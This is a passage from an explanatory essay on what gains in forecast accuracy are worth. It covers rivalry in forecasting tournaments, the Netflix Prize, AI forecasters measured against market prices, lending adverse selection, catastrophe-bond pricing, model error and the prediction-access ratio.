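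Different systems may share errors too, especially if they use similar models. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch put the chance at 7% and Preseen at 8.8%, which he found encouraging. He also asked a human superforecaster, who said 5% to 10%. Her answer is probably the better check, since she is less likely to share the AI systems' errors.

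## Valuing a gain against rivals

A website that predicts clicks better earns more from its advertisements, however well other websites predict theirs. A contestant in a forecasting tournament gets nothing for a better forecast unless it moves her up the ranking. Lenders and traders are in a similar position, because a borrower takes the cheapest loan and a trader profits only by knowing something the price doesn't reflect. When payoffs depend on rivals, even a tiny gain can decide who gets everything, but a large one may change nothing if it doesn't put the forecaster ahead of a rival.

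### Finishing ahead of one rival

Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions and the one with the better Brier score wins. The better forecaster's chance of finishing ahead is Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, where

z = gain × √(number of questions) / standard deviation of the difference

With a gain of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, z is 0.71 after 50 questions, so she has a 76% chance of winning. After 500 questions, z is 2.24 and her chance is 99%.

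This reduces to z = √(gain × number of questions) for events near 50%, under the same assumptions as the earlier table of question counts.

| Brier advantage | 50 questions | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0025 | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0004 | 56% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 53% | 59% | 76% |

Two equally good forecasters competing for a $1 million prize each win $500,000 on average. Over 50 questions, an advantage of 0.0001 adds about $28,000 to a forecaster's average winnings, while an advantage of 0.01, a hundred times as large, adds only about $260,000. The value grows roughly with the square root of the gain, as it did for a government exactly at its threshold for building flood defences. Someone already almost certain to win gets almost nothing from further accuracy, although the people who use her forecasts might still benefit.

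### Three hundred contestants

Luck matters much more when there are many rivals. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and always scores 0.25. A weaker forecaster says 40% or 60% at random and averages 0.26. The weaker forecaster beats the perfect one in about 14% of 100-question contests. Over 400 questions, *Who has the best probabilities?* puts that chance at about 2%. But if the perfect forecaster faces 20 such rivals, the chance that at least one of them wins is 95% after 100 questions and still about a third after 400.

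Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won. But when two entrants were compared, the more accurate one usually did better. An entrant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time.

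The best entrants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Entrants with errors of around 10 points differ more from one another, and so do their scores. Most of them do worse than the best entrants, but a few outscore them by chance because their errors happen to lean towards what actually occurred on question after question.

In a contest like this, a forecaster who is already near the limit of predictability barely improves their chance of winning by getting closer to it. Greater accuracy helps more when nobody is that good. When Aldous gave even the best entrants sizeable errors, more accurate entrants won more often, though winners still ranked lower in accuracy than one might expect.

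Aldous also assumed that the entrants' errors were independent, though he concedes that people who rely on the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Real tournaments have also found lasting skill. The organisers of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, put each year's top performers into elite teams. These "superforecasters" remained accurate over hundreds of new questions. Selecting a group of top performers and testing them again is much safer than trusting the winner of one tournament.

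### Bold forecasts that come true

People also admire forecasters for a single spectacular success. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters.

Suppose a boom comes in 5% of years. A careful analyst predicts a boom in 1% of years and is right half the time, while a reckless analyst predicts a boom in 20% of years and is right a tenth of the time. The careful analyst therefore correctly predicts a boom in 0.5% of years and the reckless one in 2%. If the two types are equally common, four out of five correct predictions come from reckless analysts. People could identify the reckless analysts by their false alarms, but they tend to forget those. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy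 of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's warning that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

In the Wall Street Journal data, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. One analyst is weak evidence, but others fit the pattern. Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation after a jeans maker told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

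Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions reveal nothing about competence. If the careful analyst in the example had caught more of the booms, a correct call would have suggested that the forecaster was careful. The value of a correct call as evidence depends on how often each kind of forecaster makes one, which a full record of probabilities shows directly.

### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

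When only the winner gets a prize, even a careful forecaster has reason to report a more extreme probability than she believes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two contestants and one event. The first contestant thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she now thinks she has an 80% chance of winning. However, her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18.

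*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident. Someone using their forecasts can correct for this only by working out how much each forecaster has exaggerated.

Contestants do behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 data-science contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five places, which carried prizes.

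Someone who is far ahead should do the opposite and hedge. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) consider a forecaster who knows the true chances while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. Suppose each favourite has a 90% chance of winning. If she says 90%, she beats a rival's Brier score of 0.25 as long as more than 70% of the favourites win. If she says 70%, she needs only more than 60% of them to win. Hedging worsens her expected score by 0.04 but makes her lead safer, and Monroe and colleagues prove that adding more questions doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

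The winner of the 2010 World Cup contest hedged in this way. He was ahead with a few matches left, so he submitted more cautious probabilities. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up was using. When a leader submits the same probabilities as the runner-up, the gap between them stops changing, so the runner-up can't catch up.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the strictly best policy. They use a lottery instead. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to how well she did:

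chance of winning = 1/n + (her score − the others' average score)/n

A contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with a proper score, here 1 minus the Brier score, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. In the example with one event, the contestant who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

The drawback is that the lottery is barely different from tossing a coin. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With two contestants and a Brier advantage of 0.01, the better forecaster wins each lottery 50.5% of the time. After 500 questions she has a 59% chance of the prize, compared with 99% under the ordinary rule. She would need about 50,000 questions to reach 99% with the lotteries.

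In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful contest that has used these lotteries. They instead try to reduce the noise by scoring each contestant against the combination of the other contestants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% is compared with an estimate such as 4% rather than with 100%. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. But the method may penalise a contestant who alone knows something important, because the others' forecasts won't reflect it.

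Paying every contestant according to her score avoids these problems. Organisers seldom do this, because one large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay out.

### A tie worth $1 million

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to any team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix (2009) reported that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries had taken part. The winner reduced the typical error from about 0.95 stars to 0.86.

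Two alliances of former rivals, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble, were competing for the prize on the last day. KDnuggets (2009) reports that BellKor drew level on the public leaderboard with less than half an hour left, with an improvement of 10.09%. Twenty minutes later, The Ensemble submitted an entry that reached 10.10%. But the prize depended on a separate set of hidden ratings, on which the two teams had the same score. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) explains that the rules gave victory to the earlier entry. BellKor won $1 million because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier, and The Ensemble got nothing.

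It made no difference to Netflix which team won. The company never used the winning code, according to a report quoted by the newsletter Normcore Tech. The code would have taken too much engineering work for the benefit, and Netflix was moving to streaming, where it needed a different kind of personalisation. The company had claimed that the 10% improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009).

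The last small gain in accuracy was worth almost nothing to Netflix, though it was worth a lot of money to the contestants. The contest still seems to have been good value for the company. By the time of the award, Netflix was already using ideas from two smaller progress prizes, and its chief executive thought it had got much more than its money's worth.

Markets can create similar gaps in income without a prize. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in talent can produce very large differences in earnings. Several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one, so audiences prefer the best performer. Recordings and broadcasts let that performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost.

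Forecasts are also cheap to copy. Suppose a slightly better forecasting service is worth $10 a year more than its rival to each of a million subscribers. Even if the rival gives its forecasts away, the better service can charge just under $10 and keep every subscriber, earning nearly $10 million a year while the rival earns nothing. These subscribers use what they pay for, whereas Netflix did not use the winning code. But they first have to recognise the better service, and after 50 forecasts a service with a Brier advantage of 0.01 has a 24% chance of scoring worse than its rival.

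### Knowing more than the price

A trader's most important rival is the market price, which anyone can copy for free. Matching its accuracy earns her nothing, but she can profit from forecasts less accurate than the price if they contain information the price lacks.

Whether they do depends on two numbers. One is how much worse her Brier score is than the market's, and the other is the average squared gap between her forecasts and the prices. The weighted average of forecast and price with the best Brier score gives her forecast a weight of

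½ × (1 − score deficit / average squared gap)

So her forecasts can improve on the price whenever the deficit is smaller than the average squared gap. The improvement in Brier score is the squared weight times the average squared gap.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 forecasts from a prediction market. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, but a combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight did better than either, at 0.106. By the formula, the AI's deficit of 0.015 and its weight of a third imply that it and the market typically disagreed by about 20 percentage points. A trader would have been more accurate than the market by moving a third of the way from the price towards the AI's forecast, typically a revision of about 7 points, but not by taking the AI's forecasts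 at face value.

That is a substantial edge before trading costs, but the evidence for it is weaker than 1,610 independent forecasts would provide, because the forecasts cover only 322 markets, at five dates each. The test was also retrospective. The 95% interval for the AI's weight is 12% to 47%, which is probably too narrow if it was calculated as though forecasts of the same event were independent.

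Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench showed that most AI systems do much worse against the price, although they could have tied with the price they saw by repeating it. On the benchmark's scale, always forecasting 50% scores 50, perfect forecasts score 100, and copying that price would have scored 70.9. Three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still less than copying would have scored, so their changes to the price were in the wrong direction more often than the right one, or were too large.

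A bad score alone doesn't prove that these systems add no information to the market price, since the AIA Forecaster also scored worse than the market. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much combining a model's forecasts with the price improves the log score. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading language models improved it by about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09. For a Kelly bettor without trading costs, those gains would mean growth of about 0.1% and 9% per bet.

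The human figure comes from one round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, had far more data for its language-model result, but that result mostly concerns models without elaborate research tools. Systems that did their own research seemed to add slightly more. The AIA results are consistent with this. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system's language model scored 0.116 without a search tool or the price, and 0.085 when it could search the news repeatedly. The price alone scored 0.096. A trader looking for an edge may therefore gain more from better research than from a newer model.

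A trading profit is mostly a transfer from people with worse forecasts. Society benefits only if somebody uses the corrected price to make a better decision. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point about foreknowledge in general in 1971. A trader who predicts an interest-rate decision a minute before the announcement can make a fortune, but nobody has time to do anything useful with the new price. If she instead corrects the estimated chance of a flood a year in advance, a government still deciding on its flood defences could gain far more than she does.

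### The customers a rival doesn't want

Lenders and insurers compete on price, so a firm with a weak model attracts the customers it undercharges and those its rivals reject. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose 10,000 people each want to borrow $10,000 for a year. Half have a 2% chance of default and half have a 6% chance, but no lender can tell them apart. If a default loses the whole loan and lenders have no other costs, they break even by charging everyone $400 in advance. One lender then gets a model that identifies the two groups. The model changes each person's forecast from 4% to either 2% or 6%, so the Brier gain is only 0.0004.

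The lender with the new model offers the safer borrowers loans for $390 and rejects the others. Its rival still charges $400 and gets all the riskier borrowers, who cost it $600 each on average.

| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Lender with the better model | +$950,000 |
| Lender with the old model | −$1,000,000 |
| Safer borrowers | +$50,000 |
| Riskier borrowers | 0 |
| Total | 0 |

The same people borrow and the same number default, so the whole of the better lender's profit comes from its rival.

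The rival can stop its losses by raising its charge to $600. The riskier borrowers then pay $1 million more in total, and the better lender can raise its own charge to just under $600, because the safer borrowers have no cheaper option. The better lender's profit roughly doubles, to $2 million. But if another lender acquires an equally good model, competition between the two should push the safer borrowers' charge down towards $200, and the profit disappears. Each lender may therefore have good reason to pay for a better model, even though lenders as a group gain nothing from it.

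Roger Stein, who worked on credit risk at the rating agency Moody's, and Felipe Jordão used simulations in 2003 to estimate that a moderately more powerful model could bring a medium-sized American bank millions of dollars in extra profit. In 2005 Stein showed how to set loan terms using the curve behind the C-statistic. For each cutoff, the curve gives the share of future defaulters a lender would reject and the share of good customers it would lose. For example, a lender that charges everyone $400 should reject anyone with a risk above 4%, but if it can vary its charge, it can also lend to people with a 6% risk for at least $600. A bank that values a model this way should also consider what its rivals will do, since it may keep the extra profit only until they catch up.

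Similarly, an insurer that ignores a useful risk factor overcharges safe drivers and undercharges dangerous ones, so it loses the safe drivers to rivals and attracts the dangerous ones. If a law forbids all insurers to use that factor, none of them can use it to win safe drivers from the others, and a model that includes it loses its competitive value.

Better credit models benefit society when they change which loans people take. Suppose a loan is worth $500 to each borrower and lenders charge everyone $400. Everyone borrows, but lending to each of the 5,000 people in the riskier half costs $600, which is $100 more than the loan is worth to them. If a better model leads lenders to charge these people $600, they stop borrowing, which saves $500,000 in total. If the loan is worth $700 to each of them, they still borrow at $600, and the model only changes who pays.

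## Valuing a gain on rare, costly events

Lenders and disaster insurers both have to worry about better-informed rivals. A lender that underestimates its borrowers' risk will find out within a few years, because it makes thousands of loans. But a disaster insurer covers events with a chance of 1% a year or less, so it may go decades without a claim. At those probabilities, an error far too small to notice in a Brier score can double the insurer's losses.

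Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of cover that pays out in full if a major hurricane hits a certain town. It estimates the chance at 0.5% a year, so it expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the true chance is 1%, the expected payout is $1 million a year. Correcting the forecast would improve its expected Brier score by only 0.000025.

The same half-point error would also cost $500,000 a year on $100 million of cover that paid out half the time. But an insurer that sets premiums equal to its estimate of average claims takes on $200 million of cover for each $1 million of premiums if it estimates the chance of a payout at 0.5%, and only about $2 million if it estimates 49.5%. Its losses per dollar of premium therefore depend on the ratio of the true chance to its estimate.

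| True chance | Insurer's estimate | Brier gain from correcting it | Relative entropy | Average claims per $1 million of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | $1.01 million |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.000025 | 0.00014 | $1.05 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 | $2 million |
| 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.000025 | 0.0058 | $6 million |

Relative entropy, the average log score lost by using the wrong forecast, is about 39 times as large at 1% as at 50%. A Kelly bettor who knew the true chances and could buy contracts at the insurer's estimates would grow her wealth about 39 times as fast per bet at 1%, though she would lose 99 bets in 100.

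The Brier score doesn't capture this because it gives every decision threshold equal weight, and the range from 0.5% to 1% is a tiny part of the scale. Decisions about disasters mostly have low thresholds, since precautions often cost little compared with the damage. A town that can avoid a $100 million loss by spending $750,000 a year has a threshold of 0.75%. Learning that the annual chance of the loss is 1% rather than 0.5% would lead the town to spend the money, saving it $250,000 a year on average.

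### How a catastrophe model produces a price

No town has had enough major hurricanes for an insurer to estimate the risk by counting them. Insurers instead use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of years of possible disasters. A hurricane model works roughly as follows:

- It generates a large set of storms, with frequencies, tracks and strengths based on past storms and on physics.
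- For each storm, it estimates the wind speed at every insured building and the share of the building's value that the wind would destroy.
- It applies the terms of the insurance, such as deductibles and limits, and adds up the insurer's losses for each simulated year.
- It ranks the years by loss to produce an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount.

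Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of cover for its losses between $500 million and $600 million. In 10,000 simulated years, its losses exceed $600 million in 80 years, when the cover pays its full limit, and fall between the two figures in another 40, when it pays half the limit on average. The cover's expected loss is therefore $1 million a year, or 1% of the limit.

Nobody would sell the cover for $1 million, because the seller has to keep $100 million available and might lose all of it. The price therefore includes a margin for risk, which is visible in catastrophe bonds. Investors put up $100 million, usually for a few years, and the money is held in safe assets. The insurer pays them a yearly spread on top of the interest. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the insurer keeps some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

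A bond's multiple is its spread divided by its expected loss. Lane and Mahul (2008), in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, studied about 250 bonds and found a long-term average multiple of 2.69, or 2.33 after adjusting for market cycles. Investors charged much more for American wind risk than for Japanese wind risk. They already hold a lot of American wind risk, so another American bond would tend to lose money at the same time as the rest of their portfolio. Braun (2016), in *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, examined nearly every bond issued between 1997 and 2012 and found that the spread depended on the expected loss, the territory, the insurer, the state of the reinsurance market and the spreads on corporate bonds with similar ratings.

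The margin has shrunk sharply since 2023. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average multiple for bonds issued in the second quarter of 4.82 in 2023, 3.14 in 2025 and 2.29 in 2026. Investors have put much more money into the market. Insurers issued a record $25.6 billion of bonds in 2025, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), and the market had passed $66 billion by November 2026, according to Evans' *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (2026). In October, spreads were at their lowest since 2017, Evans reports in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (2026).

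Low multiples make errors in the model more dangerous for investors. At a multiple of 4.82, the true expected loss could be nearly five times the modelled one before investors lost money on average, but at 2.29 it could be only a little more than double. On a $100 million bond with a modelled expected loss of 0.5%, a multiple of 2.29 pays investors $1,145,000 a year, for an expected profit of $645,000. If the true expected loss is 1%, the expected profit falls to $145,000.

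The multiple varied widely around the average. One bond issued in that quarter had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, so its multiple was about 2. Another had an expected loss of 0.13%. The lowest spread that quarter was 1.95%, so its multiple was at least 15. Investors want some minimum payment for tying up their money, but they may also doubt that anyone can tell an expected loss of 0.13% from one of 0.3%.

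### When the estimates were wrong

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion, and several failed. Most insurers had based their prices on their own past claims, which came largely from two quiet decades, while people kept building expensive homes on the coast. Catastrophe models already existed, and on the day of the storm the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research warned its clients that losses might exceed $13 billion. After Andrew, insurers adopted the models widely.

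The models can also change a great deal. In 2011 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), another large modelling firm, released a new version of its American hurricane model, in which winds stayed stronger as storms moved inland. Some insurers' estimated losses rose sharply, although the actual risk to the buildings they insured had not changed.

Competing firms' estimates for the same buildings also differ, sometimes by a factor of two or more. If one model gives 0.5%, another gives 1% and an insurer can't tell which is right, averaging them is an easy improvement. Using 0.75% avoids at least two thirds of the loss in log score from picking the wrong model. But the models rely on much of the same historical data, so the true probability may lie outside their range.

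Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, says that the losses of 2025, including those from the Los Angeles wildfires, fell within its modelled range. This is weak support for the models, because a range wide enough to include rare disasters will include almost any single year's losses.

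AI weather models could add to the simulations, since they can generate storms with far less computing than conventional weather models. More simulated years would reduce the error due to chance. With 10,000 simulated years, an event with a 1% chance each year occurs about 100 times, give or take 10, so the estimate is uncertain by about 10%. A million simulated years would cut that to 1%. But if the model produces twice as many strong hurricanes as nature does, simulating more years won't correct that error.

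AI weather models learn from past weather, which contains few of the most extreme storms. When researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from one model's training data, it underestimated storms of that strength. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds, told Artemis in 2026 that the industry was not yet using AI heavily.

### Fifteen hundred years of evidence

Suppose one model puts a town's annual risk of a hurricane at 1% and another at 0.5%, and the first is right. A year with a hurricane doubles the odds in favour of the first model, and a year without one lowers them by about 0.5%. On average, the natural logarithm of the odds rises each year by the relative entropy, 0.0019. Starting from even odds, it would take about 1,500 years of the town's records to reach 20:1 in favour of the first model. If the second model were right, it would take about 1,900 years to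 reach the same odds in its favour. The paired test of Brier scores would need about 6,300 years.

A century of records would do little to show whether the 0.5% model or the 1% model is more accurate. If no hurricane came in that time, the odds would favour the 0.5% model by 1.7 to 1, and if one came, they would favour the 1% model by 1.2 to 1.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test because outcomes accumulate slowly. A town provides only one a year, while a sports bettor may see thousands. Rare events can still be informative, since the 1,500 outcomes needed here are far fewer than the roughly 60,000 it would take to tell 50% from 49.5%.

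Old records also go out of date. Insured losses from severe thunderstorms in the United States rose from about $4 billion a year in 1998–2005 to over $40 billion in 2021–2025, according to Verisk data published by Artemis. Much of the increase came from new building in exposed areas and higher repair costs, so an insurer has to adjust the old losses before it can learn from them. The hazard itself may change too. Seo and Mahul give one set of hurricane losses for normal conditions and another that takes the climate into account.

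Insurers can shorten the wait by pooling records from many towns. A hundred independent towns would provide 1,500 years of records in 15 years. But one hurricane can hit several towns, and an active season raises the risk for all of them. If the correlation between outcomes in any two towns were 0.1, a hundred towns would provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, and the test would take about 170 years. Pooling also tests only the overall level of risk. A model that greatly overestimates the risk in Texas and greatly underestimates it in Florida could still get the total right.

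Near misses also help distinguish the two models. If major hurricanes pass close to a town ten times as often as they hit it, the models' forecasts for near misses should differ too, at perhaps 10% and 5% a year. Telling these apart at 20:1 takes about 145 years. The result is evidence about direct hits only if the model is right about how many near misses become hits.

Some parts of a model are much easier to check than others. A single storm can damage tens of thousands of insured houses, so insurers soon learn whether the model predicts the right damage for a given wind speed. They can also check its physics against measurements of ordinary storms. The frequency of the most extreme storms is the hardest part to check, and an investor who pays for a better estimate of it may never find out whether the new estimate was more accurate.

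### The chance that the model itself is wrong

For very small probabilities, a flaw in the calculation may be likelier than the disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

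If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

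Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of error overall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on how courts should treat such experiments, reports that a physicist discussing the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, though no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

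Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise a risk estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. This is right, but the size of the correction depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. Correcting a flaw can also lower the estimate. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

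The correction matters less for ordinary insurance. Suppose a catastrophe model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 3%. A modelled risk of 1% then becomes 1.2%, while a modelled risk of 0.01% becomes about 0.31%, or 31 times as much. For a very remote risk, an investor should therefore care more about a second, independent way of estimating it than about a slightly better model.

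Ord and colleagues recommend using multiple independent arguments to assess a risk. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They also suggest checking whether the model also correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters, and appointing a red team to argue that the risk is real.

### How bad, as well as how likely

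Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that skill at yes-or-no forecasts is a poor guide to how well someone will handle real losses, which can be of any size. A trader may think the market will probably rise and still bet on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley positioned itself to profit from a mild decline in the housing market, but to lose heavily in a severe one. The decline was severe, so the bank lost money even though it had predicted the direction correctly.

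The problem is worst when losses have fat tails, so that the largest few events account for much of the total. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The expected loss from events above a high threshold is then

threshold × chance of exceeding it × α/(α − 1)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster costs more than $1 billion. Multiplying the two gives $10 million. But if the tail exponent α is 1.16, the value at which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the expected loss is about $73 million. If α is 1.10, it is $110 million. A forecaster could know the 1% exactly and still be wrong about the expected loss by tens of millions of dollars.

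This objection is correct for anyone whose losses have no limit, such as a government that will have to rebuild a region. It matters much less for a seller of limited cover. An investor who covers the $100 million of losses above the first $1 billion has an expected loss of $946,000 if α is 1.16 and $949,000 if it is 1.10. The shape of the far tail hardly matters to her because she pays nothing beyond her limit, and the insurer or its customers bear the losses above it. Her expected loss is her limit multiplied by an average of yes-or-no probabilities, each the chance that losses exceed a particular amount between $1 billion and $1.1 billion.

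Taleb and others have also criticised forecasting tournaments for offering false comfort about extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments behind superforecasting were never meant to measure such risks. They asked about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the methods that improved those forecasts may help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

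They also argue that Taleb can't avoid estimating small probabilities. Society can't fully guard against every imaginable catastrophe, so someone has to judge which threats are plausible enough to act on. They ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate a modest gain in skill with rough accuracy curves. These imply that, to catch half of all events, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms in 31% of the cases where no event occurs, and superforecasters in 16%. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to events with a 1% chance, but if it did, an ordinary forecaster's alarm would be right 1.6% of the time and a superforecaster's 3.1%. Both would nearly always be wrong, but someone for whom acting is worthwhile only when the chance of an event is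 above 2% should act only on the superforecaster's alarm.

### Asking people for very small probabilities

People have little practice with probabilities below 1%, and the usual rewards give them little reason to be careful. Suppose a tournament pays forecasters $100 per Brier point. Someone who corrects a forecast from 1% to the true probability of 0.5% earns an extra quarter of a cent on average. The same correction would earn about 15 cents under the log score at the same rate, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the log score for rare events.

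Experience in a field doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by national security officials from over forty countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially likely to expect things that didn't happen. Most of these judgments weren't about one-in-a-thousand risks, but the same overconfidence would do more damage with rare events, since a person who treats a 1% risk as "almost impossible" may underestimate it by a factor of ten or more.

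In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, while the subject experts' was 6%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap, and there is no record of past human extinctions to settle it. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers asked the public for odds of "1 in X" and showed them examples of familiar rare events, the typical answer was many thousands of times lower than when they asked for a percentage. A decision-maker who needs an estimate should ask for it in both forms, and be wary of acting on it if the two answers fall on opposite sides of her threshold for acting.

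## Comparing better prediction with other uses of the money

A useful gain in accuracy can still be a poor buy, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. A health service trying to prevent heart attacks, for example, could spend money on testing people's genes or on getting more of them to take their statins. Similarly, any agency that uses forecasts to decide whom to help could buy better forecasts, or it could use the money to help more people, help them sooner or help them better. To choose, it has to compare how much benefit each option adds per dollar.

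### The prediction-access ratio

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares better prediction with other uses of the money for programmes that can help only a small share of the people who would benefit.

Suppose a school district has 100,000 pupils and can tutor 2,000 of them. Tutoring is worth $500 to the average pupil, but the benefit varies between pupils with a standard deviation of $1,000. A model predicts each pupil's benefit, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true benefits. The district tutors the 2,000 pupils with the highest predictions. If predictions and benefits follow bell curves, then

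average benefit per pupil in the district = α × μ + γ × σ × φ(z)

Here α is the share of pupils tutored, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefit, and γ is the correlation. As before, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, but z is now the point with a share α of the area to its right. When α is 2%, φ(z) is 0.048.

The first part of the formula, $10 per pupil, is what the district would get by choosing pupils at random. The second part, $14.50, is what prediction adds. The district can increase the total in two ways:

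- Tutoring another 1,000 pupils, which raises the share from 2% to 3%, adds about $1.09 million.
- Raising the correlation from 0.30 to 0.31 adds about $48,000.

The prediction-access ratio is the first gain divided by the second, or about 22 here. Perdomo proves that when places are scarce and the average benefit is small compared with its variation, the ratio for equal steps is within a factor of four of γ/α, so it grows as places become scarcer. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone finds a job, the ratio is almost always even larger.

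The ratio leaves out costs, so the district has to add them. At $400 per pupil, the extra 1,000 places cost $400,000. The better model is a better buy than the extra places only if it costs less than about $18,000.

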